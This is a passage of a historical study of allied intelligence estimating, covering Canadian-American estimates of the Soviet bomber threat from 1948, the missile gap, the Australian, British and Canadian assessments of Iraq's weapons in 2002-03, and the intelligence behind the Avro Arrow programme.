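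The first product of this procedure was ACAI 5 (American-Canadian Agreed Intelligence), dated 21 October 1948. The division of labour in Ottawa suited Canada, because the Americans had far more data on Soviet forces, while Canada supplied the sections on how the Soviet Union would use them. Barnes (2023), in *Arrows, Bears and Secrets*, writes that in 1948 the two countries agreed that Moscow would soon be able to send about 200 Tu-4s, the Soviet counterpart of the American B-29 bomber, but that these would carry conventional bombs and could not do significant damage. Canada had thus won the main point in dispute that spring, even though the agreed number of bombers was twice Canada's own estimate.

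### Whether 1953 was a dividing line

The teams had divided ACAI 5 into two periods, 1949–52 and 1953–56, because the Americans expected the first Soviet atomic explosion in 1953. When the Canadian committee reviewed the paper in November, it objected to the division because it feared that military planners would take 1953 for a critical date after which war became more likely. Nobody in Ottawa believed that. The Canadians would have preferred to concentrate on 1956. *Agreed Intelligence* suggests that they may have cared more about when the Soviet Union could deliver bombs in large numbers than about when it first exploded one.

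Bill Crean, the diplomat who chaired the Canadian committee, asked for another conference, which met in Washington from 2 to 10 December. The Americans wanted two estimates, one of present conditions for an emergency plan and one for long-range planning, while the Canadians wanted a single estimate. The teams compromised by giving each subject two sub-headings, 1949 and 1956. They also had to replace Soviet naval figures that the Americans had taken from the wrong year. The new version of the estimate was ACAI 5/1.

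Canada and the United States argued about how planners would read a date. The Canadians reasonably worried that a year in a heading could look like a forecast of war, even if it was chosen for technical reasons. The two sides do not seem to have argued about whether 1953 was the right year for the Soviet bomb.

### The bomber figures of 1949

In February 1949 Major General W. E. Todd of the US Joint Intelligence Group sent Ottawa a list of amendments to ACAI 5/1. The Americans now saw a marked increase in the Soviet air force's ability to damage North America. One amendment put the number of B-29-type bombers and transport aircraft at two and a half times the British estimate that the Royal Canadian Air Force had.

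Wing Commander William Weiser, the Canadian director of air intelligence, told his colleagues that the American figures "would not bear critical analysis". He suspected that the US Air Force, then in dispute with President Truman and Congress, had exaggerated the figures because it wanted to expand. In 1944, American officers had told Canadians that the services' budgets would suffer if Congress learned that war was unlikely. Weiser's suspicion was plausible, but a motive to exaggerate does not show that a figure is wrong. The British estimate was better evidence against the American figures.

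Crean refused to accept the amendments by post and asked for a conference. In May the Americans replied that the US Air Force and the Royal Air Force had recently agreed on the higher figures, which undercut the British estimate that the Canadians had relied on. The Canadians then asked to examine the basic intelligence behind the count jointly with the Americans.

The Americans offered to print separate national figures side by side. The Canadians refused because without agreed intelligence the two countries could not prepare an acceptable joint plan. The dispute, which also covered the production of larger bombers comparable to the American B-36, delayed the Basic Security Plan that spring. Canada eventually accepted many of the American positions. The new paper, ACAI 5/2, was dated 24 June 1949, and the Canadian Chiefs of Staff approved it in August.

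### The maximum-capability assumption at work

The Canadian committee sent ACAI 5/2 to the Chiefs of Staff with a covering memorandum explaining how the teams had counted. The teams had made the maximum-capability assumption that the Soviet Union would use every weapon capable of reaching North America against it, although they knew that the Soviet Union would "inevitably be engaged in hostilities elsewhere".

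The memorandum also justified the assumption on the grounds that a realistic figure would have required a worldwide survey of Soviet strategy, which the combined teams could not carry out. Canada's own committee had used a similar assumption in JIC 3/48, perhaps to allow comparison with the American paper. Caution was another argument for it. Brigadier Valentine Boucher, Britain's director of military intelligence, argued in September 1949 that planners needed to see the Soviet Union's maximum capabilities and that anyone scaling them down should be careful.

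The objection is that the Soviet Union could not use the same bombers against North America and Europe at once. In JIC 4/48, another paper of 1948, the Canadians had reasoned that the Soviet Union could protect itself from strategic bombing only by seizing the places from which its enemies would fly, above all in western Europe and the Middle East. Those campaigns would need aircraft too. If planners for Europe and planners for North America each assume that the whole bomber force would be used in their region, they count the same bombers twice, and the alliance prepares for an attack twice the size of any the enemy could mount.

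A later Canadian calculation, in the Directorate of Air Intelligence's *Forms and Scales of Soviet Air Attacks Against North America* (1953), shows how much the assumption can matter. Barnes dates the paper to April 1954 in the text and to 9 April 1953 in a footnote. The footnote is right, since the paper has 9 April 1953 typed on its first page and discusses a future war beginning between July 1953 and July 1954.

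The Royal Canadian Air Force's intelligence directorate estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,000 Tu-4s in service, 850 in the west of the country and 150 in the Far East. To attack North America and return, the bombers would have to fly from forward bases. The Murmansk area had six suitable or easily improved airfields and a railway to supply them. Northeast Siberia had about 80 airfields of all kinds, but the directorate could not confirm that any of them was fit for medium bombers. The region had no railway, its sea route was seasonal, and trucks could use most of its few roads only in winter. Bombers could refuel there, but the Soviet Union could not sustain a major campaign from the region.

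| What the analyst counts | Bombers | Share of about 1,000 Tu-4s |
|---|---|---|
| Every Tu-4 in service | About 1,000 | 100% |
| Those that could reach targets on one-way missions | About 160 | 16% |
| Those likely to reach targets on two-way missions | About 35 | 3.5% |

The directorate thought the two-way attack the most likely, but it could reach only the northwest of the continent. On one-way missions the bombers could reach targets in about 60 percent of North America, though the Soviet Union would have to accept losing every aircraft and crew. Neither estimate of bomber numbers allows for losses to Canadian and American defences. If those defences stopped one bomber in five, 28 of 35 or 128 of 160 would get through. The small Soviet stock of atomic bombs also limited the damage an attack could do.

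The directorate concluded that the existing threat was "not great" and that the Soviet Union could not seriously disrupt North America's war effort before 1956 or 1957. All three rows of the table are consistent with the same intelligence. The number of bombers falls from 1,000 to 35 because the analyst accounts for range and bases, which are matters of capability, and for whether Moscow would sacrifice its bomber force, which is a matter of intention. A cautious planner may have good reason to prepare for 160 bombers, provided the estimate makes clear what the Soviet Union would be giving up.

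### An error that three allies shared

Canada wanted to take part when the Americans and British wrote their own estimates, both because of its experience with the bomber figures and because it knew the estimates would shape the plans of the new North Atlantic alliance. The Americans agreed to a trial, and teams from the three countries met in Washington on 12 September 1949. The Canadians had orders to ensure the conference considered attacks on North America in relation to campaigns elsewhere.

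On 14 September the conference's scientific committee, with members from all three countries, estimated that the Soviet Union could test its first atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and would probably do so in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had already tested one in late August, and Truman announced the test before the conference ended.

The Americans had pressed for 1953, the year that had divided ACAI 5 in 1948. The date appeared in a Canadian-American estimate and again in a three-country one. A reader might have taken this for confirmation, although the later paper largely repeated the earlier forecast. The Canadians had already seen how this could happen when they received an American-British estimate, written at about the same time as ACAI 5, and noticed that the Americans had used the same basic intelligence for both.

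Earlier estimates had been more accurate. According to Valero, the American Joint Intelligence Committee judged in October 1945 that the Soviet Union was probably capable of developing atomic energy within five years, and the 1946 appreciation gave three to five years as the time an enemy might need to build a bomb. These estimates were of what was possible rather than the most probable date, but the scientific committee's earliest possible date was also too late. JIC 3/48 gave no date for Soviet atomic bombing because too little was known about Soviet ability or plans. The allies then agreed on 1953, which proved wrong.

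The error affected Canada's case as well as the American one. In JIC 3/48 the Canadians had assumed that the Soviet Union would not build bombers able to reach North America unless it had an atomic bomb for them to carry. By late 1949 it had one, and the defence minister told colleagues that although earlier assessments had forecast only diversionary attacks, Canada might now face raids by aircraft carrying atomic bombs.

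The conference's paper, ABCI 15, had two parts. Part II, on the years 1956–57, depended on the atomic forecast and was useless. The British committee refused to endorse it, and a Canadian officer learned that only three copies remained in Washington. Part I, on a war in 1950, contributed to NATO's first defence plans, though most members of the alliance did not know it existed. Canada introduced special security measures to keep it secret from them, because the three governments did not want the others, especially France, to suspect that they were running the alliance among themselves.

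ABCI 15 also set out an open disagreement on its first page. Britain and Canada expected three to four months of Soviet preparation before any attack in 1950, while the Americans thought the Soviet Union could strike without mobilising first. An American officer wanted the paper to refer to the "Anglo-American Powers", which left out Canada's name, and the Canadians gave way under strong pressure without getting even a footnote.

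### Hidden differences and Canadian gains

The three-country conference was the only one of its kind, but the Canadian-American papers continued. Both countries became much more worried after the Soviet test and the invasion of South Korea in 1950. According to Barnes, their agreed assessment of early 1951 described the growing bomber threat in alarming terms, although the two countries still disagreed about details of the projected numbers and capabilities.

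In April 1952 the Canadian committee told the Chiefs of Staff that the differences between the Canadian and American estimates came from interpretation, not facts. On almost every point Canada had chosen lower estimates of Soviet production, forces and capabilities than the United States had. If the two staffs had been guessing independently from ambiguous reports, each should sometimes have had the higher estimate. The consistent gap suggests a difference of habit or interest, although it does not show which side was closer to the truth.

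Barnes identifies three ways drafters handled differences between the two countries' estimates during the 1950s. They chose wording vague enough for both countries to accept, gave a range instead of a single figure, or printed the two national views separately. The October 1952 paper estimated that the Soviet Union would have 500 medium bombers by mid-1957. Both sides accepted that figure, but the Canadians expected 200 heavy bombers and the Americans 250. The Canadian air force issued its requirement for the Avro Arrow interceptor a few weeks later.

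Separate figures, ranges and vague wording hide disagreement to different degrees. Separate figures let planners see what each side believed, and Canada, which had rejected them in 1949, later accepted them. A range can mislead, because a reader may take "200 to 250" for shared uncertainty when each side has settled on a different end of it. Vague wording hides the most, since planners cannot tell that there was a dispute.

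Canada nevertheless considered the process worthwhile. After the 1948 conferences, its drafting team reported that the Americans had been open-minded and had given Canadian views full weight. The Americans had also supplied much more information on Soviet forces, science, manpower and mobilisation than Canada could collect, and had accepted Canadian intelligence without questioning its sources. The team concluded that the Canadian system "at no time needed to fear comparison". The team was judging its own work, but Canada did gain a lasting capacity. Barnes writes that it built up its own analytical staff largely to play a full part in the joint assessments. According to the summary of Barnes's book in Canada Declassified's *Watching the Bear*, Canada's success in negotiating the differences was instrumental in giving the two countries a common basis for defence planning.

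The team was also proud that Canadian calculations "very closely paralleled" the American ones. *Agreed Intelligence* suggests this was perhaps because the allies were already exchanging intelligence. If so, the match did not independently confirm the American figures.

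## How committees check an ally's estimate

The Canadian and American teams of 1948 merged their drafts into one text, so neither country had a separate estimate to compare with the other's. Historians can learn more from cases where several allied committees judged much the same evidence separately and the facts later became known. This happened with Soviet intercontinental missiles between 1957 and 1961, and with Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological) in 2002 and 2003.

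### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a warhead to North America. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies judged that December that the Soviet missile programme might be a crash effort, and many Americans came to believe that their country was falling behind. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird published by the CIA, describes this "missile gap" as a comparison between planned American missiles and a reasonable but wrong forecast of the Soviet force.

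The agencies had good evidence only about tests. Radars and U-2 spy planes could follow activity at the test ranges, but the planes did not photograph most of the areas where the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed in February 1959 to have organised mass production, and a CIA paper that June presented the claim as fact. The missile needed so much ground equipment that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational site. Many analysts also took early preparations for two newer missiles as signs of a wide deployment of the old one.

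The American agencies could not agree on a number. Their joint estimate of August 1960 therefore gave three forecasts of the Soviet ICBM force.

| Forecast by | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | 35 | About 200 |
| CIA | Between the other two | Between the other two |
| US Army and Navy | A few | About 50 |

All three estimates were too high. Historians usually count four operational Soviet launchers, so the air force's figure for mid-1961 was about 50 times too large and the army and navy's about 12 times. Bird and Bird point out that the air force, which exaggerated the most, also stood to gain the most from a large Soviet threat. But the army and navy competed with the air force for money, so their lower figure may also partly reflect self-interest. None of the agencies had much evidence beyond a few test flights and rough guesses about factory capacity.

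### From possible to probable forces

In the first years after Sputnik, the agencies mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could have by a given date. They took the date when the first missile might be ready, assumed a production rate that Soviet industry could manage, and calculated the total. This method resembles the maximum-capability assumption that the Canadian and American teams had used for bombers, since it leaves out whether Soviet leaders would want that many.

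In late 1959, American estimators began to project the missile force that the Soviet Union would probably build, instead of the one it could build. Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, explained the change to Congress in January 1960. A probable force is usually smaller than a possible one, because governments have other uses for their money and may prefer to wait for a better weapon. It is therefore a better guide for a country deciding how many missiles to buy.

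But forecasting a probable force means judging intentions, and the agencies had the least evidence about those. Democrats in Congress, including Senator Stuart Symington, accused the Eisenhower administration of changing the method to justify a smaller defence budget. Nobody could refute the charge without better information about the missiles. Even with the new method, the services' figures for mid-1961 differed by a factor of four.

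### The British estimates

The Joint Intelligence Committee in London made its own forecasts. According to *Living in the shadow* (O'Daly, 2016), much of the intelligence on long-range missiles came from American radars in Turkey and the Aleutian Islands, and Britain had access to it. British and American missile experts also held special conferences. The historian Huw Dylan compared the two countries' estimates and found that they used very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence, but that the British were more accurate about ICBMs. He attributes this to British and American analysts starting from different assumptions, with a degree of conservatism in both establishments.

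British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles were relatively poor for most of the same period. Those missiles could reach Britain from Soviet territory, but not the United States. The committee therefore judged the threat to its ally better than the threat to its own country, although British ministers had more need of accurate estimates of the threat to Britain. O'Daly finds that when Harold Macmillan's government cancelled Blue Streak, Britain's own ballistic missile, it used intelligence that later proved inaccurate.

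### What satellites and Penkovsky changed

In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Analysts still needed pictures of every likely site to show that the Soviet Union had deployed hardly any missiles. In December 1960 the agencies that expected a large force were still arguing for their view, although satellite photographs of large areas had shown little to support it. As coverage improved, photo interpreters established that suspected sites had nothing to do with ICBMs or were barely under construction.

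Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, reported in 1961 that senior Soviet generals thought the first ICBM a failure, that Khrushchev was bluffing and that very few of the missiles were operational. The agencies waited for better satellite evidence before cutting their estimate in September to between 10 and 25 launchers, and one agency still held out for more. The United States was ahead by then and probably had been since 1959.

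The more accurate British forecast did not end the argument in Washington. An ally's separate estimate can show another way to read the evidence, but the Americans changed their minds when they got new evidence.

### Iraq: two Australian agencies, one body of evidence

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors destroyed many of Iraq's prohibited weapons, but they left in December 1998 without accounting for all of them. Flood (2004), in *Report of the Inquiry into Australian Intelligence Agencies*, stresses that the missing quantities were discrepancies in the accounts, not a known stockpile. In some cases Iraq had supplied the starting figures and nobody could verify them. The United States and Britain nevertheless argued in 2002 that Iraq still had such weapons and was making more. They invaded in March 2003, and search teams found no stockpiles.

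Before Australia joined the invasion of Iraq, two of its agencies had assessed the country. The Office of National Assessments (ONA) advised the prime minister and other ministers, and the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) mainly served the armed forces. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on ASIO, ASIS and DSD, chaired by David Jull, held the first inquiry into their work and reported in *Intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2003).

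The Jull committee found that about 97 percent of Australia's intelligence on Iraq came from partner agencies, chiefly American and British. The number of reports rose tenfold between the first eight months of 2002 and the seven and a half months before the war. Only 11 percent of the earlier reports and 22 percent of the later ones came from people whose previous information had proved reliable. The rest came largely from people with no track record or with an unclear motive, such as members of groups opposed to Saddam Hussein. Australian agencies generally accepted the reliability grades that their partners gave.

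ONA and DIO had access to the same material and held similar views until September 2002. In a joint paper that July, they suspected small stocks of chemical and biological weapons and called the nuclear evidence patchy and inconclusive. The Jull committee compares their later wording in its chapter *The Assessments of the Australian Intelligence Community*. On 12 September, ONA reported "no firm evidence" that Iraq was making new chemical or biological weapons. A day later, in an unclassified compilation for ministers to draw on, it described Iraq as "highly likely" to have them. By 31 January 2003, it had concluded from signs of concealment that Saddam "must have" such weapons. DIO still thought Iraq probably had a limited old stock, which might have deteriorated, but reported at the end of December that it knew of no new production.

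The agencies also differed on particular items of evidence, as the committee shows in *The Accuracy of the Assessments*, another chapter of its report:

- **Uranium from Africa.** ONA noted in September 2002 that it had not seen the intelligence behind this British claim, but by December it was referring to Iraq's apparent effort to buy uranium abroad. DIO did not take up the claim in the assessments the committee saw and still thought it unlikely that Iraq would obtain material for a bomb.
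- **Aluminium tubes.** American agencies disagreed over whether Iraq wanted these for enriching uranium. Both Australian agencies reported the dispute in July. ONA left it out of the compilation for ministers, urged caution a week later, and by December seemed to assume again that the tubes were for a nuclear programme.
- **Mobile laboratories.** In December ONA stated that Iraq was hiding weapons work in mobile facilities. DIO wrote in March 2003 that nobody had yet found the evidence needed to confirm this.
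- **Drones.** DIO rejected reports that Iraq was converting fighter aircraft into drones and doubted that its drones could spread chemical or biological agents. The US Air Force also dissented from the American view that the drones were mainly for this purpose. The service that had exaggerated most in 1960 was among the sceptics here, on a subject it knew well.

The two Australian inquiries disagree about when ONA's and DIO's assessments diverged. The Jull committee dates the change to 13 September 2002 and found it hard to explain. Flood places the only significant divergence in late January 2003, after some imprecise wording from late December. He finds that just one judgement in the September compilation differed from earlier reporting, and only in degree. Flood had better evidence, having read large amounts of raw and assessed intelligence and interviewed many of the people involved,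 while the committee saw only extracts, including passages from 14 of DIO's 189 or more reports. But he was also judging an agency he had once led as director-general (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2023). Both inquiries agree that DIO came closer to the truth. Flood found no political influence on either agency, and the committee received no evidence of any.

### Britain and Canada

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee wrote a classified assessment on 9 September 2002, and on 24 September the government published a dossier based on the committee's work. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Iraqi weapons of mass destruction* (2003) judged the assessment balanced but, as the Jull committee reports, criticised the dossier for leaving out uncertainties and a written dissent from the Defence Intelligence Staff, the defence ministry's analysts. Their chemical weapons expert could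 not point to solid evidence that Iraq was producing chemical weapons. The dissenters were told that new intelligence existed but was too sensitive to show them.

Lord Butler, a former Cabinet Secretary, reviewed the episode in 2004 and concluded that the specialists should have seen the new report. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had withdrawn that report in July 2003 after losing confidence in how it had reached the service. Butler found no deliberate distortion, but thought that the dossier had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified. He also suspected that analysts had overcorrected for having underestimated Iraq's weapons before 1991.

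*Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2016), the fourth volume of the report of Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. It also held that the committee should have told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the intelligence had not established beyond doubt that Iraq was still producing them. The report singled out the committee's chairman, John Scarlett, for criticism, according to the Guardian's *Spy agencies 'produced flawed information on Saddam's WMDs'* (2016).

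Canada stayed out of the Iraq war. At the end of August 2002, its main assessment body, the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, led a paper on Iraq's weapons, which Barnes, the historian of the joint Canadian-American bomber estimates, describes in the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*. The Canadian analysts thought any chemical agents or missiles left from 1991 could exist only in very small quantities and would probably no longer work. They saw no convincing sign of new chemical production. They reasoned that a revived nuclear programme would need far more equipment and raw material than the scattered items the Americans had pointed to, and that Iraq could hardly hide all of it. They were least certain about biological weapons, which a state can make in small laboratories, and could not rule out that Iraq had smallpox.

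| Body | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|
| ONA, Australia | Highly likely to have them; by late January 2003, "must have" | Saddam had not given up his ambition; the tubes might be for enrichment |
| DIO, Australia | Probably a limited old stock; no known new production | No weapons; unlikely to obtain the material |
| British dossier | Had them and had recently produced more | Had sought uranium from Africa |
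| Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, Canada | Any remnant very small and probably unusable; no convincing sign of new chemical production; biological weapons uncertain | American evidence unconvincing |

Barnes directed the secretariat's Middle East and Africa division at the time, so he has a stake in this story. The Canadian government has released only part of the record, so he also relied on interviews with people who had worked on the assessments. His main finding is plausible, but it comes mostly from people describing their own success. According to CKOM, a Canadian radio station that reported on his study, he qualified his claim that Canada did better than most countries with "as far as is publicly known".

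### What ministers heard

Australian ministers received DIO's reports as well as ONA's. But in his speech to parliament on 4 February 2003, the prime minister, John Howard, quoted from the British dossier and the American National Intelligence Estimate, the joint assessment of the US agencies. Both were more emphatic than anything Australian agencies had been prepared to write. ONA checked the speech, but for the foreign material it checked only whether Howard had quoted accurately, so the allied estimates reached parliament without an Australian check on their substance. DIO's director later told the Jull committee that his agency would probably not have called the threat "real and unacceptable".

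The Jull committee compared the unclassified version of the American estimate of Iraq's weapons, published in October 2002, with parts of the classified text released in July 2003. The unclassified version left out the State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme, the US air force's dissent on drones and a table in which the agencies admitted low confidence about when Saddam might use the weapons. Australian agencies told the committee that they received the full classified text only on 22 January 2003, almost four months after the Americans issued it.

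In London, Alastair Campbell, Blair's press secretary, sent Scarlett 16 suggested changes to the dossier, most of them to strengthen its wording. Campbell objected that "may" was weak in a passage on the claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes, and Scarlett replied that he had tightened the language. Campbell had not seen the underlying assessments. The claim came from a single source, who had it second-hand.

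The secretariat sent Canadian officials appraisals of American public statements, and often had to point out that the evidence did not support what the Americans had said. Jean Chrétien, the prime minister, made clear that the intelligence he saw did not back up the American claims.

These differences may have mattered less to the decisions than the inquiries imply. Michael Heazle, an international relations scholar, argues that Iraq was a failure of policy and that calling it an intelligence failure teaches the wrong lesson. Some Australian evidence supports this, as DIO judged that the United States was committed to military action whatever the intelligence assessments. In Canada, according to Sayle's *But he has nothing on at all!* (2010), Chrétien had decided early, and advice from diplomats and intelligence officials only reinforced his refusal. Even when a committee checks an estimate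 well, ministers may already have decided on other grounds.

### What makes a check work

A committee that receives only its ally's conclusions can do little more than accept or reject them. Britain had American radar data in the late 1950s and could draw its own conclusions from it. In 2002 the British chemical weapons specialists could not see the report that was supposed to answer their objection, so they could not find its faults. Compton's committee had faced the same problem in 1941 with G. I. Taylor's blast calculation.

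Access to an ally's raw reports does not always let a committee check the sources behind them. Australia's ONA and DIO told the Jull committee that they saw virtually all the American and British reporting on Iraq, but the source descriptions mostly came from a small set of standard phrases. The Flood inquiry found little sign that analysts questioned the sources. The agencies could check their allies' reasoning much better than they could check the reliability of their allies' informants.

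Separate assumptions help a committee check an ally's estimate, because allies that read the same reports with the same assumptions tend to make the same mistake. Many American analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons as soon as possible, so they took a lack of evidence as a sign that he was hiding them well. Canadian analysts thought he might have suspended the work for a time, so they were willing to consider that they saw no activity because there was none.

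The effect of this assumption can be worked out with a standard rule of probability. Let H be the claim that Iraq has an active programme. After a search that finds nothing, the odds on H become

new odds = old odds × P(nothing found, if H is true) / P(nothing found, if H is false)

Suppose an analyst is 80 percent confident that Iraq has the programme, or odds of 4 to 1. If Iraq can hide everything, a search will find nothing whether or not the programme exists, so the analyst should still be 80 percent confident after any number of empty searches. If a search would find traces of a real programme half the time, each empty search halves the odds. One lowers them to 2 to 1, or 67 percent, and three independent searches lower them to 1 to 2, or 33 percent.

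The UN inspectors who returned in November 2002 made 731 inspections of 411 sites in four months. By February they had found no prohibited weapons except a few empty chemical munitions. ONA gave these results little weight. Flood doubted that a better process would have changed the basic judgement that Iraq had weapons, because the opposite conclusion would have been much harder to support. The Canadian paper is evidence against his view, since it was written with largely the same information and did not reach that judgement.

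One check is whether the people who produce an estimate are independent of those who use it. The US Air Force both estimated the Soviet missile force and wanted money to match it. In London, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee negotiated wording with the prime minister's press secretary. The Butler review recommended that future chairmen be demonstrably beyond influence, and therefore probably in their last post.

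In Australia, DIO was more sceptical than ONA, even though ONA's founding act protects its conclusions from outside direction and DIO had no such protection. DIO's assessments went to commanders whose troops would face whatever weapons Iraq had, which gave it a practical reason to be accurate but also a reason to prepare for the worst.

Pressure can also come from an ally. Barnes reports that Canadian ministers did not try to shape the analysis, but that some officials wanted it closer to the American view. They feared for Canada's access to American intelligence and asked why anyone should trust a tiny secretariat over the whole American intelligence community. The flow of American intelligence on Iraq did fall sharply after Canada refused to join the war. It recovered several months later, when the problems with the American estimates had become clearer.

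A written dissent can help an ally as well as the government that commissioned the estimate. The American estimate of 1960 showed the three missile forecasts side by side, so a reader could see how far apart the agencies were and which one expected the most missiles. In 2002 the State Department's analysts also had their dissent printed in the classified text, but the public and America's allies did not see it in the version released that October. Canadian analysts knew from the press and other channels that many of their allied colleagues had doubts. This made them more confident in their own doubts, so their judgement was not wholly independent.

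### Whether the better committee was lucky

When several committees judge the same question, one of them may be right by chance. Suppose that four committees each independently have a one in four chance of reaching a sceptical conclusion, whatever the evidence shows. The chance that at least one will be sceptical is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68 percent. If the threat turns out not to exist, historians may credit a sceptical committee's methods for a conclusion it reached by chance.

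The same bodies' records on other questions lend this objection some support. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did better than the Americans on ICBMs, but did poorly on shorter-range missiles and was badly wrong about Iraq. DIO was the more accurate Australian agency on Iraq, but in the same months it underestimated Jemaah Islamiyah, the Islamist network behind the Bali bombings of October 2002. ONA had by then rated the terrorist threat in South-East Asia as high. DIO may simply have been slower to believe in threats, whether or not they were real. Canada's analysts had also preferred lower figures than the Americans in the early 1950s, so habit may partly explain their scepticism in 2002.

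The best evidence that a committee was not just lucky is its reasoning before the answer was known. The Canadian analysts worked out what a revived Iraqi nuclear programme would require and noticed that most of it was missing. DIO separated old stocks from new production and looked for evidence of each. DIO does less well on this test than its reputation suggests, because it also thought that Iraq probably still had a limited stock of chemical weapons, which the search teams did not find.

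## How an estimate becomes a weapons decision: the Avro Arrow, 1952–1959

In the late 1950s, Canada's habit of preferring lower estimates than the Americans affected an expensive weapons programme. The Avro CF-105 Arrow was a supersonic interceptor, a fighter meant to shoot down bombers before they reached their targets. The Royal Canadian Air Force (RCAF) asked for it in 1952, and the government cancelled it in February 1959. Barnes, working from recently released papers, traces which estimates officials had at each decision. Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) reported to the Chiefs of Staff, who advised the Cabinet Defence Committee, a group of ministers.

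### A requirement without an estimate

The RCAF issued its requirement in November 1952, a few weeks after Canada and the United States had agreed a joint estimate of the Soviet bomber force in 1957. According to a later summary, the air force expected to face 400 to 500 aircraft flying at just under the speed of sound and at up to 55,000 feet. In the joint estimate, Soviet heavy bombers flew at two-thirds of the speed of sound and had a ceiling of 45,000 feet. The figures differed partly because the RCAF was planning for ten years ahead and the joint estimate was for only five.

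Barnes finds no sign that anyone wrote an intelligence assessment for the requirement. Air force officers projected the progress of Western aircraft design, assumed that Soviet designers would keep up, and added a margin for surprises. They were confident because an earlier Canadian fighter, the CF-100, had succeeded and because the RCAF received 69 percent of Canada's defence spending in 1951 and 54 percent in 1952. Barnes considers this method a legitimate way to choose an aircraft. But it led the RCAF to demand twice the speed of sound and a ceiling of 50,000 feet, which stretched the technology of the time and contributed to the delays and rising costs.

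In their paper for the 1952 talks with the Americans, Canadian analysts had already judged that the Soviet Union could have long-range missiles in production by 1957 and might then cut back its bombers considerably.

Ministers first discussed the Arrow in late 1953. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the chief of the air staff, drafted a memorandum for them that used the same reasoning as the requirement. He argued that because Britain and the United States were developing jet bombers, it was "reasonable to assume" that the Soviet Union was too, and that such bombers could attack from 1958. The ministers recommended that development go ahead. Two months later, a joint Canadian-American estimate gave much the same date and forecast about 100 Soviet heavy jet bombers by that time.

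### The bomber gap and the speed-up of 1955

In February 1955 Slemon asked ministers to speed up the programme, and on 3 March the Cabinet Defence Committee approved an order for 40 aircraft. The defence department justified this by citing the "unexpectedly early emergence" of Soviet long-range jet bombers and nuclear weapons. Nobody had asked the JIC whether the threat had changed. The joint estimates had already covered the two new Soviet jet bombers, which NATO called the Bison and the Badger, and the analysts did not change their view much when the Soviet Union displayed them in public.

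Barnes attributes the speed-up mainly to public alarm. The Soviet air force had shown the Bison at the May Day parade of 1954, and American politicians and officers began to warn of a "bomber gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have more intercontinental bombers than the United States. The alarm grew in 1955, when Soviet pilots flew the same Bisons past spectators several times to make the fleet look larger. Barnes writes that 18 aircraft were made to look like 28, while the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of American estimates, says that 10 were made to look like at least 20.

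The bomber gap can explain at most part of the decision, because Canadian ministers approved the order before the Soviet fly-pasts of May and July 1955, which did most to inflate American estimates. Only the earlier stage of the American debate could have influenced the speed-up. The first Bisons, the bombers that caused the alarm, could not fly an intercontinental mission, and the Soviet air force soon withdrew them and later converted them to tankers.

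By September 1955 ministers were worried enough about the Arrow's rising cost to order a review, which took a week. Group Captain Ross Ingalls, the air force's director of intelligence, worked on it. An annex to the review contained the first intelligence estimate written specifically for the Arrow. It described two "hypothetical" Soviet aircraft, a jet bomber carrying a missile and a supersonic bomber, and estimated that by the mid-1960s the Soviet Union could send 600 of the first and possibly 200 of the second against North America. The annex made clear that there was no direct evidence of either being built. The review's planners nonetheless named them Hustler and Hornet and used them for much of the analysis that supported the Arrow.

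Slemon went further in a briefing to the other Chiefs of Staff, describing an attack by 1,000 long-range bombers. His description echoed the US Air Force's view and exceeded the estimates in both the review and the JIC's assessments. The Chiefs decided that the briefing to ministers should not be too specific about the threat. In December the cabinet cut the order from 40 aircraft to 11.

### Two forecasts from the same evidence

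The Canadian and American forecasts of Soviet heavy bombers moved further apart after 1955. Canada's Joint Intelligence Bureau (JIB), which monitored Soviet industry, explained the gap in a February memorandum, *USSR* (1957). The two countries agreed about how many heavy bombers Soviet factories had built by mid-1956, but for the next two years the US Air Force expected 570 more and the Canadians expected 280. The Soviet Union would therefore have 470 operational heavy bombers by mid-1958 on the American forecast and 240 on the Canadian one.

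The Americans assumed four factories would be building heavy bombers, but the Canadians had evidence of production at only two, with a combined output of four to six aircraft a month. The British estimates were lower still. The bureau thought that both it and the US Air Force had been overestimating production, but that the Air Force was slow to change its official estimates, which reflected a "party line". It saw no way to reconcile the forecasts and suggested that the two countries agree to disagree.

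According to Barnes, the actual Soviet force in 1958 was about 95 heavy bombers and tankers. The Canadian forecast was about two and a half times that number, and the American forecast about five times. Much of Canada's later accuracy came from cutting its estimate again within a year.

### How the Canadians wrote the paper of January 1958

Avro unveiled the Arrow on 4 October 1957, the day the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. At a Chiefs of Staff meeting later that month, the chairman, General Charles Foulkes, called for a new study of the Soviet threat before any further decisions on the aircraft. The Chiefs gave the job jointly to the JIC and the Joint Planning Committee, whose members normally used the JIC's estimates but did not help to write them. On 29 October, without waiting for the study, the cabinet authorised 29 pre-production aircraft.

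The JIC's drafting staff wrote the paper, and the air force's planners tried to change it. At one meeting the RCAF member presented American and British intelligence reports that he said undermined the draft, and proposed footnotes recording his service's disagreement. The other members replied that any new intelligence should go to the JIC first. A diplomat at the meeting concluded that the RCAF member would oppose the paper however the intelligence estimates changed, because the air force would resist any suggestion that the Arrow was not urgent. Ingalls supported the drafters, although he was an air force officer.

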